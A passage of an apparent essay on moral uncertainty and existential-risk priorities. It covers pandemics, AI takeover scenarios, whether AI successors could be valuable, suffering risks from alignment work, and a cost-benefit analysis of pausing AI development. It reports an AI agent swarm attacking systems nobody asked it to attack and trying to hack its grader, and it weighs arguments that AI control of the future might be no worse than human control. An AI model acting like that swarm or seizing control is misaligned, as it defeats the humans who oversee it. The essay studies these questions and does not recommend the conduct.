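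In one of its examples, about engineered pandemics, terrorists have gained access to bioweapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity of culture and moral opinion, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If we set *K*₀ to 1, the lower risk adds 0.01 and the damage subtracts 0.05, so the government does more harm than good. A loss of a little over 1% would cancel the benefit.

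Bostrom's defence is that any reasonably good civilisation would eventually reach something near the best. The essay replies that a dictator who never aged might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it, and that a society might work hard for a mistaken ideal. If these replies are right, people working to prevent pandemics can't rely on survivors to repair the damage done by the measures that saved them.

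### Who else would use the space

So far the comparison has been with a universe that stays empty. Let *V* be the value of what humanity's descendants would do with the resources they could reach. If humanity dies out, others use a share *q* of those resources, and a given amount of resources is worth *k* times as much in their hands as in ours. Without humanity the same part of the universe is then worth *q* × *k* × *V*, so the gain from survival is

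*V* − *qkV* = *V*(1 − *qk*)

If *V* is positive, the gain shrinks as *q* and *k* grow and turns negative once *k* exceeds 1/*q*.

In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, Maxime Riché estimates *q* from earlier models of how often civilisations arise and how they spread. In these models, life has to pass through a series of unlikely steps before it produces a civilisation that can travel between stars, and each such civilisation then takes all the space it can reach. Riché's best guess, based on Tristan Cook's 2022 simulations, is that other civilisations would recover 84% of what humanity leaves. This figure is approximate because he measured it from areas on one of Cook's published graphs. His more conservative figure, based on a 2019 analysis by Finnveden, is 64%.

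Both figures depend on which decision theory one uses. Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about. Evidential decision theory also counts what the act indicates about other agents, and in a large enough universe these would include exact copies of us who choose as we do. Counting these copies gives more weight to universes with many civilisations, because more copies live there. On the causal view, nearly empty universes matter most, because our descendants would reach the most resources there. On this view, *q* is much lower.

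| Basis for the estimate of *q* | *q* | Value of *k* above which survival is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Cook's simulations, counting exact copies | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| The same, allowing for stars that burn out | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| Finnveden's analysis, counting exact copies | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| Cook's simulations, causal effects only | probably below 0.5 | probably above 2 |
| Finnveden's analysis, causal effects only | probably below 0.01 | probably above 100 |

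The adjustment for stars is needed because others might arrive up to 40 billion years after humanity would have. Riché thinks the most useful resources are about as likely to be stars as resources that barely decay, such as dark energy. After allowing for the chance that another species on Earth replaces humanity early, he estimates a 30% chance of losing about 20% of the resources, an expected loss of 6%.

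The possibility of that other species is also a reason to raise the estimates. Riché expects the Earth to stay habitable for another one to two billion years, and intelligence might evolve again in that time. This possibility matters on the causal view too, even in a universe with no aliens. Intelligence seems more likely to evolve again after a pandemic than after a large asteroid impact, because a human pathogen could leave the other primates and most of the living world intact.

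The value of *k* is even less certain. Riché starts from the view that humanity is probably typical, so an average civilisation would do about as much good with the same resources. That makes *k* about 1 and, on his best guess, reduces the gain from survival to 16% of *V*. He suggests that preventing extinction by bioweapons would then matter 84% less than improving the values of the civilisation humanity creates.

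Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect *k* to be lower if *V* is positive, because our considered values probably depend on human culture and the human brain, so aliens would share fewer of them. If *k* is 0.5, survival is worth 58% of *V*. For *k* to exceed 1.19, aliens would have to do better by our own standards than our descendants would. Factory farming and genocide don't show that humans are worse than the average civilisation, because we have no other civilisation to compare ourselves with. If settling space requires unusual cooperation, that would apply to our descendants as well as to aliens.

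There is also an objection to treating *k* as a fixed number. If people on Earth could make their civilisation better or worse than *V*, it is arbitrary to assign aliens the value we happen to have now instead of one we could reach. Riché replies that this hardly matters if our efforts change the total by less than 1%. He concedes that the difference may become large if we become much more certain of our effects, for example if we are choosing the values of the first superhuman AI.

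The formula also works for people who think the human future would be bad. If *V* is negative, survival still makes things better if *qk* is greater than 1, so the replacements must be worse than humans by enough to make up for the resources they never reach. If *V* is −1, *q* is 0.84 and the replacements are 10% worse than humans, survival makes things worse by about 0.08, compared with 1 if nobody replaced humans. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this should move pessimists a long way towards neutrality and move optimists only moderately in the other direction. The same reasoning applies if AI systems replace humanity, though a pandemic that struck before anyone built such systems would leave none behind.

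For someone with imprecise credences, doubt about *k* is enough to leave the sign of the gain from survival open. Suppose she is certain that *V* is positive and accepts 0.84 for *q*, but thinks *k* could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The gain then lies between +0.58*V* and −0.26*V*, so maximality permits her either to prevent the pandemic or to leave it alone. If she counts only causal effects and uses Finnveden's analysis, *q* is close to zero, so *k* hardly matters and nearly all of the doubt about the sign disappears.

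### Letting survivors decide

One reply is that humanity doesn't have to decide now whether to settle space. Extinction is irreversible, while survivors could study the question for centuries and stay on Earth if they concluded that expansion would do harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the benefit of keeping this choice open "option value." The argument appeals to people with very different moral views because it relies on future people knowing more than we do.

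However, to refuse expansion on moral grounds, a society would need good values, an accurate picture of what expansion would involve, the will to give up large economic gains, and enough coordination to stop every group that wanted to leave. Such a society would probably settle space fairly humanely anyway, so it would have the least need to refuse, while a cruel or indifferent society wouldn't refuse.

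Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with invented numbers. They assume a 50% chance that the future belongs to good agents and a 50% chance that it belongs to indifferent ones. They also assume a 50% chance that we would conclude, after reflection, that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, and a 50% chance that we would reach a more balanced view. The table gives the value of settling space in each case.

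| Our view after reflection | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering matters far more | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced | −5 | +100 |

The average is −3.75. Good agents who concluded that suffering matters far more would stay at home, which changes −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25. Most of the expected harm comes from the −100 case, in which the indifferent agents settle. If someone could veto settlement in every bad case, the average would be +25.

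Their model of option value gives a similar answer. When the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and +0.9, the option is worth 0.07. A perfect veto would be worth about 0.22, roughly three times as much, if the uncertainty follows a bell curve centred on zero. The option is still a benefit on nearly every moral view, and it could be decisive for someone who would otherwise put the value of survival near zero.

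The possibility of replacements weakens the option further, because survivors who chose to stay on Earth would leave the rest of space open to others. If those others used it as badly as we would have, and *q* were 0.84, staying on Earth would prevent only 16% of the harm.

### Side effects of the work

Efforts to prevent extinction-level pandemics would also help prevent smaller ones that kill hundreds of millions of people and cause societies to collapse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think such catastrophes are much more likely than extinction and could leave the survivors with worse values and a more reckless race to develop dangerous technology. They roughly estimate that preventing these catastrophes has about half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction. They also expect international cooperation on disease surveillance to make the world more stable. These effects, which they consider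 good even on views that focus on suffering, are their main reason for calling work against non-AI extinction risks robustly positive.

However, a collapse might delay or prevent space settlement, which someone who expects settlement to be terrible would count as a benefit. Anyone who cares mainly about stability could also promote it directly, without choosing projects for their effect on extinction.

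Pandemic prevention can also raise the risk it is meant to reduce. Scientists who make a virus more transmissible to study it could release it by accident, and the methods they publish could help someone who wants to build a weapon. Publicity about how few defences exist could attract attackers as well as funding. The $250 billion programme would cut the chance of extinction by about 1 in 2.2 million over the century. A research project that increased the chance by the same amount would cancel the whole benefit, and no calculation can rule out an increase that small. Better hospitals and faster reporting of outbreaks are safer in this respect because they create no new pathogens and teach nobody how to make one.

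## Preventing AI takeover when AI systems would inherit the future

A pandemic that killed everyone would leave nobody on Earth able to replace humanity for a very long time, but after an AI takeover the AI systems would remain. Whether they killed everyone or kept people alive but powerless, they could settle space and run a civilisation as large and long-lived as any that humans would have built. Preventing a takeover therefore gains only the difference in value between a human-controlled future and an AI-controlled one.

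Greaves and MacAskill expect an AI system with almost any goal to seek more resources, which gives it a reason to settle the stars and create a large workforce. Nearly all the workers might be AI systems, but their lives could still go well or badly. Greaves and MacAskill count this large future population in favour of AI safety work. On some theories of population ethics, extinction is not bad in itself, because people who never exist aren't worse off. Many of those theories still imply that it is good to improve the lives of a population that will exist anyway. People who expect civilisation to do more harm than good can also support the work, since it aims to make that civilisation better.

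The effects should also last. According to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can) would make it feasible to preserve detailed values far into the future. Institutions that ran on such systems could pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. That persistence is a reason to care which future comes about, but it doesn't show which one is better.

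### The difference between the two futures

Let the human-controlled future be worth 1 and the AI-controlled future be worth *A*. If some piece of work cuts the probability of takeover by *d*, the expected gain is

*d* × (1 − *A*)

The table shows the gain from cutting the risk by one percentage point (*d* = 0.01), for three values of *A*.

| What the AI-controlled future is like | *A* | Expected gain |
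|---|---|---|
| Nothing in it has value | 0 | +0.01 |
| Its inhabitants have good lives, but it falls short of the human future | 0.7 | +0.003 |
| It is somewhat better than the human future | 1.1 | −0.001 |

Someone who finds all three rows reasonable can't tell whether the work does more good than harm, and under maximality she may either do it or not. The table also assumes the human future is good. If that future is bad, preventing a takeover helps only when the AI future would be worse.

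Moderate optimism about AI successors lowers the estimated value of preventing AI takeover but still leaves it far above that of bednets. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% or more this century, and they estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. On their smallest estimate of the future population, 10¹⁴ people, each $100 then does as much good as saving 100 lives, compared with 0.025 for bednets. If *A* is 0.7 instead of 0, the figure falls to 30 lives, still over a thousand times the figure for bednets. If *A* is 1.1, each $100 does as much harm as losing 10 lives.

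The deaths of all eight billion people alive today would be a terrible loss, but they amount to less than one part in 100 trillion of a future with 10²⁴ people. For someone who counts all lives equally, these deaths would determine whether preventing AI takeover is good overall only if the futures with and without takeover were almost exactly equal in value.

### What AI successors might want

The best-known picture of a worthless AI future is the paperclip maximiser, an AI system that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. It is based on a view of intelligence that readers of the Effective Altruism Forum associate with the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and a system could be extremely good at that without having or wanting consciousness, joy or friendship, which humans happen to value.

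Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want), defended a milder version of this worry in a 2018 essay. Many people feel they should be glad for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks these people are comparing AI systems to children, and that a company is just as good a comparison. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe pursuing some strange equivalent of profit. He also warns against confusing whether an AI system deserves kind treatment with whether its plans for the universe have any value, since it might deserve kindness even if its plans are worthless. Companies could make this confusion worse by building systems that are very good at seeming sympathetic.

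He nonetheless thinks that some unaligned systems, meaning those that don't share human preferences, would be good successors. He would rather give these systems control than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor has to be worth at least 0.9. For unaligned AI in general, he guessed that whatever good came from the systems pursuing their own ends would recover only about 25% of the value we lose by building them, but that more thought could change this estimate to 0% or to above 90%. If *A* is 0.25, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point gains 0.0075.

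Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, is more optimistic about AI successors. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he argues that total utilitarians, who want to maximise the sum of everyone's welfare, have no clear reason to favour alignment. To him, a person's wish for a luxury watch seems no nobler than an AI system's wish for a paperclip, and the satisfaction of getting either could have moral value. He also doubts that real systems would have random goals, because companies train them largely on human data. He expects them to learn human concepts of what matters, even if their preferences end up somewhat different.

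Barnett's conclusion applies only to that moral view. He thinks alignment is clearly valuable for anyone who cares mainly about people alive now, or about the survival of the human species for its own sake. He rejects the second outlook as a bias in favour of one species.

### Whether anyone would be there to benefit

Consciousness could make a large difference to *A*, because on many views a universe of unconscious machines contains nothing good or bad. Barnett expects advanced AI systems to be conscious. He argues that if humans and octopuses are both conscious, consciousness probably evolved at least twice, since their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. He adds that leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a computer might copy.

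The octopus argument suggests that consciousness isn't a rare accident among animals with complex nervous systems, but it is no evidence that software can be conscious. The argument from theories is more relevant, although it depends on the theories being right.

Suppose AI successors have a 70% chance of being conscious, and would be as valuable as a human civilisation if they are. *A* is then 0.7, as in the middle row of the table. But they might have more intense experiences, or use resources more efficiently to support good lives. If a conscious AI civilisation is worth 1.6 times as much as a human one, *A* rises to 1.12 and preventing a takeover does harm. Doubt about whether AI systems are conscious is therefore not enough to put *A* below 1.

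The same doubt applies to a future under human control, in which most minds might be digital and work for people. Barnett argues that whether those minds were conscious would depend mainly on economic efficiency, and that its effect would be much the same under AI control. Human control might still help if people investigated the question first and deliberately created minds with good lives.

### Good lives on purpose

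Barnett and his critics mainly disagree about whether humans would do that. Barnett thinks they mostly wouldn't, because few people are total utilitarians and people create other conscious beings mainly to use them, as they do with farm animals. Many people also want to keep nature wild, though a utilitarian might think the land would be better used for data centres full of happy minds. Once AI systems serve human wishes, Barnett expects people to spend most of the resources on themselves and their families. A small human population with very high incomes could then have less total welfare than a huge population of AI systems that each consumed less.

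In the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an AI safety researcher replied that nearly all the value in either future would come from beings trying to create it, which is in line with Brauner and Grosse-Holz's point about deliberate effects. Two agents who both wanted to create good experiences could still disagree so much about which were best that one would rate the other's results 100 times lower than its own per unit of computing. If that were the only difference between the two futures, *A* would be 0.01.

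The researcher also thinks a small minority of people could be enough. Suppose 10% of people want to use vast amounts of computing to create good lives, and the other 90% compete for status by buying land on Earth or the prettiest stars. The 10% could buy most of the computing cheaply, because the others would have little interest in it.

Barnett replies that happiness counts equally whether its motive is selfish or altruistic, so an AI system that gives itself an intensely good experience adds as much welfare as one that creates a second happy system. That seems right, but the researcher doubts that the systems would want such experiences. The researcher thinks current training methods are more likely to produce systems that care about outcomes in the world than about how they feel. The researcher admits that working in the field may have biased this view, and says that none of these points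 amounts to a strong case that AI successors would be worse.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, offered a simple model in the same discussion. Imagine a million possible sets of values that fit humanity's general moral concepts, and suppose that 1,000 of them have equal influence over a human-controlled future. If yours is one of the 1,000, it gets a weight of 1/1,000. Now suppose that an AI system draws *S* sets of values at random from the million. The chance that yours is among them is *S* / 1,000,000, and if it is, it gets a weight of 1/*S*. Its expected weight is

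(*S* / 1,000,000) × (1 / *S*) = 1 / 1,000,000

which is a thousandth of its weight under human control, whatever *S* is.

The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that AI values are drawn at random. If AI systems learn from human writing, they may be much more likely to pick up values that humans hold. Suppose the AI future has room for only ten sets of values, and yours has a 2% chance of being one of them. Its expected weight is then 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, twice the 0.001 it gets under human control. So the model gives a good reason to expect human control to serve your values better if you know nothing about what AI systems want, but that advantage could shrink or disappear if you know they learned from human writing.

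### Whether human values would stay put

Barnett points out that human values change as well. Utilitarianism barely existed as a cultural force 500 or 1,000 years ago, and each generation may want something its parents would have rejected. He asks why replacement by AI systems with unknown values would be a disaster if replacement by our great-grandchildren isn't. The question gets harder if people use genetic engineering or copy their minds into computers, since the people who control the distant future may then have little in common with us.

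Shah answers that he expects to share more values with future humans than with unaligned AI systems, because he has much more background in common with the humans. He would regard it as a disaster if a future generation valued war and slavery. The other researcher expects human preferences to change far more over the next ten million years than they did over the last 2,000, but thinks that thoughtful people who reflect for long enough will substantially agree. Nobody has tested whether they would, or whether anyone would want to reflect for that long. A small group of humans who never reflect could also end up in control.

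Even so, human control has one advantage that does not depend on agreement. If people kept control, they could later decide to create AI successors and hand over the universe to them, but control would be hard to regain once lost. Christiano and several of Barnett's readers support alignment because it keeps both options open.

This option can outweigh an optimistic estimate of *A*. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI successors would be worthless and a 50% chance that they would be worth 2.2. The average is 1.1, so the simple table says that preventing a takeover does harm. Now let *h* be the probability that people would recognise valuable successors and hand control to them. The human-controlled future is then worth

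0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (2.2*h* + 1 − *h*) = 1 + 0.6*h*

This exceeds 1.1 if *h* is greater than 1/6. At *h* = 0.5, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point gains 0.002 instead of losing 0.001.

Barnett thinks keeping humans in charge gives special weight to human values, so it isn't a neutral way of waiting for more information. It also helps only if humans would choose well, which is the same weakness as in the argument for letting the survivors of a pandemic decide about space settlement. Humans who had just won control over their machines might be very reluctant to give it up. Still, one in six is a low bar, and only someone very pessimistic about humans would think they had almost no chance of clearing it.

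### How AI successors would treat others

Christiano's most unusual argument is about cooperation. He finds the golden rule compelling and thinks it might extend to aliens and AI systems. If a civilisation could not build an aligned AI without a serious risk of extinction, it might, as a good cosmic citizen, prefer to let someone else take its place.

He illustrates this with a plan he calls implausible, in which a civilisation simulates evolution on a computer until intelligent life appears. It tests whether the simulated people would hand over control in the same way if they were in its position, and gives them control of the real world only if they would. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds, which seems better than each facing a 10% risk of extinction. The tests would exclude civilisations that accepted control from others but never gave it up. If only one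 civilisation in ten passed, it would take about ten attempts to find a suitable one.

The argument gives some support to handing control to an AI system chosen for its willingness to cooperate, but very little to letting a system take control by force. Seizing power from people who object is evidence that the system doesn't follow the golden rule. If the system also cares about nothing of value, its takeover could be worse than human extinction, because it might fill space that an alien civilisation would have used better.

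It is less clear that preventing AI takeover does good if humans would treat AI systems badly. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that deserve moral concern, it would be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity. A human-controlled future might therefore contain a great many mistreated minds, which would lower its value and raise *A* in comparison.

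### When safety work might add suffering

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, Michael St Jules (2021) asked why anyone should expect AI safety work to reduce these risks more than it increases them. A single AI system that wiped out humanity and had no interest in consciousness might leave a universe with almost no suffering. If safety work prevented this, the survivors could create huge numbers of suffering minds or fight wars with other powerful agents.

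St Jules notes that this depends on the AI system. It might create suffering as a by-product of its other aims, for example by running simulations to gain information. It might also come into conflict with agents who care about suffering and could be threatened with it. But if neither happened, extinction would be the less painful outcome.

Partly successful alignment might be worse than none. A forum user, kokotajlod, pointed St Jules to the idea of keeping an AI system's design far from any design that would lead to an outcome worse than extinction. St Jules inferred that research on teaching human values to AI systems could be dangerous, because a system that understands what we hate most might be only a small error away from pursuing it. The simplest such error is a reversed sign, which would turn an instruction to minimise suffering into one to maximise it. Kokotajlod agreed with St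 Jules's inference but added that many other factors mattered.

The fullest answer came from steve2152, a user who works on the safety of advanced AI and declared that as a conflict of interest. He compared building an AI system to throwing a dart. The bullseye, a system that does what people want, has a high positive score. Some areas around it have very negative scores, because a system with goals vaguely like ours might create suffering. A dart that misses the board scores zero, because a system whose only goal is paperclips has no reason to create suffering.

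If developers were likely to miss the dartboard and build AI with random goals, better aim could do harm by moving the dart into the board's bad areas. But steve2152 thinks developers will hit the board without help from safety researchers, because everyone who builds an AI system wants it to do roughly what they intend. Better aim would then mostly move darts from the bad areas to the bullseye. He limits this claim to the kind of AI system he considers most likely, since other kinds might end up with random goals even after reasonable efforts to prevent it.

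Some invented scores illustrate the disagreement. Suppose the bullseye is worth +1, the bad areas −0.5 and a miss 0. One percentage point of probability in the bullseye then offsets two in the bad areas, so safety work is good overall if it adds more than one point to the bullseye for every three it moves from a miss onto the board. If the bad areas are worth −10, it has to add more than ten points to the bullseye for every eleven it moves onto the board. People who worry most about suffering therefore need much stronger evidence that the work succeeds fully.

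St Jules doubted both parts of the answer. He saw a continuum between random goals and perfect alignment, and he wasn't convinced that even the last steps towards perfect alignment would reduce suffering. A better-aligned system might care more about conscious beings and so create many more of them, some of whom would suffer. Someone who cares mostly about suffering might therefore give even perfect alignment a negative score.

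Steve2152 thought this was too pessimistic. If one team studies the rules of a new board game for an hour while an equally skilled team watches television, he would bet on the first team, even though neither has had any feedback. In his view, most technical safety research is positive on some reasonable beliefs and harmless on the rest. One example is an analysis of what would happen if a stray cosmic ray flipped a bit in an AI system's memory. St Jules thought such research was much rarer, because publishing it might help people with different priorities or draw attention away from more important problems.

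Another user, ofer, argued that safety work makes humanity more likely to reach a long period of careful reflection, which could be the best hope even for people who care most about suffering. He also warned that people who have made a career of AI safety, himself included, are probably biased towards thinking it does good.

St Jules eventually described his position on value-learning research as complex cluelessness. His test was whether almost every reasonable and informed person would accept a trade-off, which is close to the standard maximality sets for calling one option better than another. He looked for a portfolio of projects in which some would offset the risks that others might increase, and did not conclude that safety work is harmful.

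### Evidence from existing AI systems

Most of these arguments are predictions about what future systems will value, and the evidence from existing ones is hard to interpret. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects AI systems to work largely within existing institutions, as he would expect of genetically engineered people who were smarter than everyone else. He considers the possibility that the ethical behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, is fake. Either way, GPT-4's answers to users are weak evidence about the systems of 2026, which can carry out long tasks on their own.

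Some of the more recent debate is about what values companies should give their AI systems. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill recommends making superintelligent systems very risk averse, paying them for their work and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. A risk-averse system might prefer a modest but certain payment to a risky attempt to take over. If the plan worked, people would share the future with AI systems, and the choice between the two futures in the table would be less stark.

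As of 2026, nobody can infer from an AI system's good behaviour what it would do if it controlled the whole future. The systems that matter for *A* are also unusual, because they are the ones that would seize control. If most AI systems turn out to be decent and cooperative, that suggests takeover is less likely, but it is much weaker evidence about *A*, since the decent systems are the least likely to take over.

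## Slowing or pausing AI development

Building powerful AI systems more slowly is one way to make an AI takeover less likely. Researchers would have more time to learn how to control such systems, and governments more time to write rules for them. But a delay could also change who builds the most powerful systems first, and it would leave the world facing its other dangers for longer without help from advanced AI.

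### From a six-month pause to a speed limit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading companies did not pause. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the idea made little sense at the time, because researchers could not have used the extra months well. He says the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

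By September 2026 Amodei had two reasons to want a slowdown. AI systems were speeding up AI progress by helping to build their own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He thinks that one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

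Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with him, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But President Trump refused, and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls for a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. Companies would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work. The law would also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei doesn't say where the thresholds should be.

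Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. It has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it gets better at detecting misuse. These details come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a round-up of news and reactions.

A waiting period delays each generation of models by at most its own length. Gaining one of the extra years that Amodei hopes for would take about four generations with a 90-day wait and about 26 with a 14-day wait. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task.

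### A long future makes waiting cheap

Nick Bostrom gave the classic argument for patience in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. Every year in which humanity fails to settle space, stars burn fuel that could have supported a huge number of lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay wastes only a tiny fraction of the total. Suppose the fraction is one billionth. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of

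0.01 / 0.000000001 = 10,000,000 years

Bostrom likewise concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify waiting more than ten million years. He assumed that the future would be good on average, and that assumption is open to the same doubts about outcome robustness that arise for asteroids and pandemics.

By the same arithmetic, a two-year delay does as much harm as a rise in existential risk of 0.0000002 percentage points. Whether the delay does good therefore depends almost entirely on its effect on total risk, and even a tiny increase would make it harmful. Bostrom's argument gives no reason to think that a delay makes the world safer.

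### How a delay changes the risk

The most direct benefit of slowing down is more time for safety research. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about 50 years to bring the risk close to zero. On those figures, the risk falls by an average of one percentage point a year. He calls the figures very uncertain. The rate could fall as researchers solve the easier problems, or rise as more people join the field. Amodei's reason to expect faster progress now is that current models behave badly in ways researchers can study directly.

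More time would also let the public debate what it wants from AI, and let governments set up agencies that can test models and block dangerous ones. A small disaster can persuade people to prevent a larger one, and the attack on Hugging Face did more to change Amodei's mind than an abstract argument would have. A complete halt would slow learning from incidents, although researchers could still study existing models.

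However, a delay prolongs exposure to dangers that a well-aligned superintelligence might remove. McAleese takes his estimates of these dangers from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics together add only about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies add about 8 points over the century, or about 0.08 points a year if spread evenly, though the risk might come in bursts as people invent new weapons. Slowing down those technologies too would reduce the risk added by delaying AI.

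Another danger is an overhang. If companies stop training new models while chips and methods keep improving, they could use all those improvements at once when the pause ends, and AI would advance suddenly. McAleese adds that cheaper hardware would let more groups build superintelligence, including small ones that can't afford safety staff.

A pause might also let less careful developers take the lead. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, which suggests at least one rival wasn't slowing down.

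### A two-year delay

Suppose that each year of delay cuts AI risk by 1 percentage point and adds 0.1 points from other dangers, close to McAleese's figures. Suppose too that the loss of leadership to less careful developers adds a one-off cost of *L* points, somewhere between 0 and 3. A delay of *t* years then changes total risk by

−1 × *t* + 0.1 × *t* + *L* = *L* − 0.9*t*

| Length of delay | *L* = 0 | *L* = 1.5 | *L* = 3 |
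|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −0.9 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| 2 years | −1.8 | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| 4 years | −3.6 | −2.1 | −0.6 |

A two-year delay changes total risk by between −1.8 and +1.2 points, and it does good only if *L* is below 1.8. Someone who finds the whole range of *L* reasonable can't tell whether the delay helps, and maximality permits her to support or oppose it.

Longer delays look better in the table because the harm from lost leadership, *L*, stays fixed while the benefits accumulate. But *L* may grow with the length of the delay, since rivals have more time to catch up. If it grew by 1.5 points a year, no delay would reduce the risk.

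The risk from lost leadership, *L*, is the chance that the delay lets a less careful developer build superintelligence first, multiplied by the extra risk if it does. A 10% chance of a developer whose system is 30 percentage points more dangerous gives *L* = 3. If the leading companies all slow down together, that chance could be near zero. If only one company stops for two years, the pause will last several times longer than its lead. It also barely changes when someone builds superintelligence, so researchers gain much less than two years. A two-year pause by one company therefore helps less and adds more risk than the same pause by everyone.

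The example also treats all kinds of existential risk as equally bad. As with preventing AI takeover in general, the benefit of a delay is smaller if AI successors would create something of value. If a human-controlled future is worth 1, an AI-controlled one 0.9 and extinction from other causes 0, then cutting AI risk by 2 percentage points gains 0.002, and adding 0.2 percentage points of extinction risk loses 0.002. The delay then has no net benefit, even if *L* is zero.

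### What anyone could measure

Records of asteroid impacts, pandemics and near misses in nuclear war can help check estimates of the risk from other dangers, but the dangers with a record account for only about 3% of the 0.1 points. Most of the rest comes from engineered pathogens and technologies that nobody has invented yet, and the estimates for those are judgements.

Researchers can measure part of what a company loses by giving up its lead. Release dates and test scores show how far apart companies are, and a company that slows down can watch whether its rivals do the same. Researchers can also compare how often different companies' systems cause incidents. Using that comparison to estimate a difference in the probability of catastrophe is much harder, because the probability would depend on systems no company has built.

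The benefit of safety research is the largest term in the example apart from *L*, but it is the hardest to measure. Researchers can count the faults they find and fix, but no record links those counts to the probability of losing control. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 20% risk would pass five such tests in a row 33% of the time, and one with a 19% risk would do so 35% of the time. Nobody has a test this direct, and even with one, a year's progress of one percentage point would be very hard to detect.

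### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper looks at timing from the point of view of existing people, who will nearly all die within a century if nothing changes. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live about 1,400 years. Building it at once, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, then raises life expectancy if

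(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result leans heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence raised the average only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

In Bostrom's model, waiting can still make sense if the risk from launching is falling, but delay does a lot of harm because about 2.5% of people die each year. If the risk starts at 20%, launching now gives each person an expected 1,120 years of life. Waiting a year while the risk drops to 19% gives about 1,107. If the risk falls by one percentage point a year, a year's delay is worthwhile only when the starting risk is above about 58%. At a starting risk of 20%, safety research would have to cut the risk by about 2 points a year to justify the delay.

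On this view, the main harm from waiting comes from the death rate, which is well known, rather than from the uncertain 0.1 points. Someone who accepts the example's other figures and a 20% risk does not need to estimate the harm from lost leadership, because the delay is already bad and lost leadership could only make it worse.

How long to wait before launching AGI can depend on whether the goal is to benefit existing people or to give humanity the best chance of a long future. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021) models the second goal. In this model, humanity should wait until the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch falls to the yearly risk from other dangers. Suppose AI risk starts at 20%, research removes about 5% of the remaining risk each year, and other dangers add 0.1 percentage points of risk a year. Humanity should then wait about 46 years,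 until AI risk is down to 2%. Under Bostrom's formula for existing people, the same starting risk and rate of progress mean that humanity should launch immediately.

In Bostrom's model, the best delay is longer if people care less about years in the distant future or refuse to gamble the life they have for a much longer one. It is still usually a few years at most, unless the starting risk is very high. Some versions give priority to the old, the sick and the poor, which shortens the delay because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

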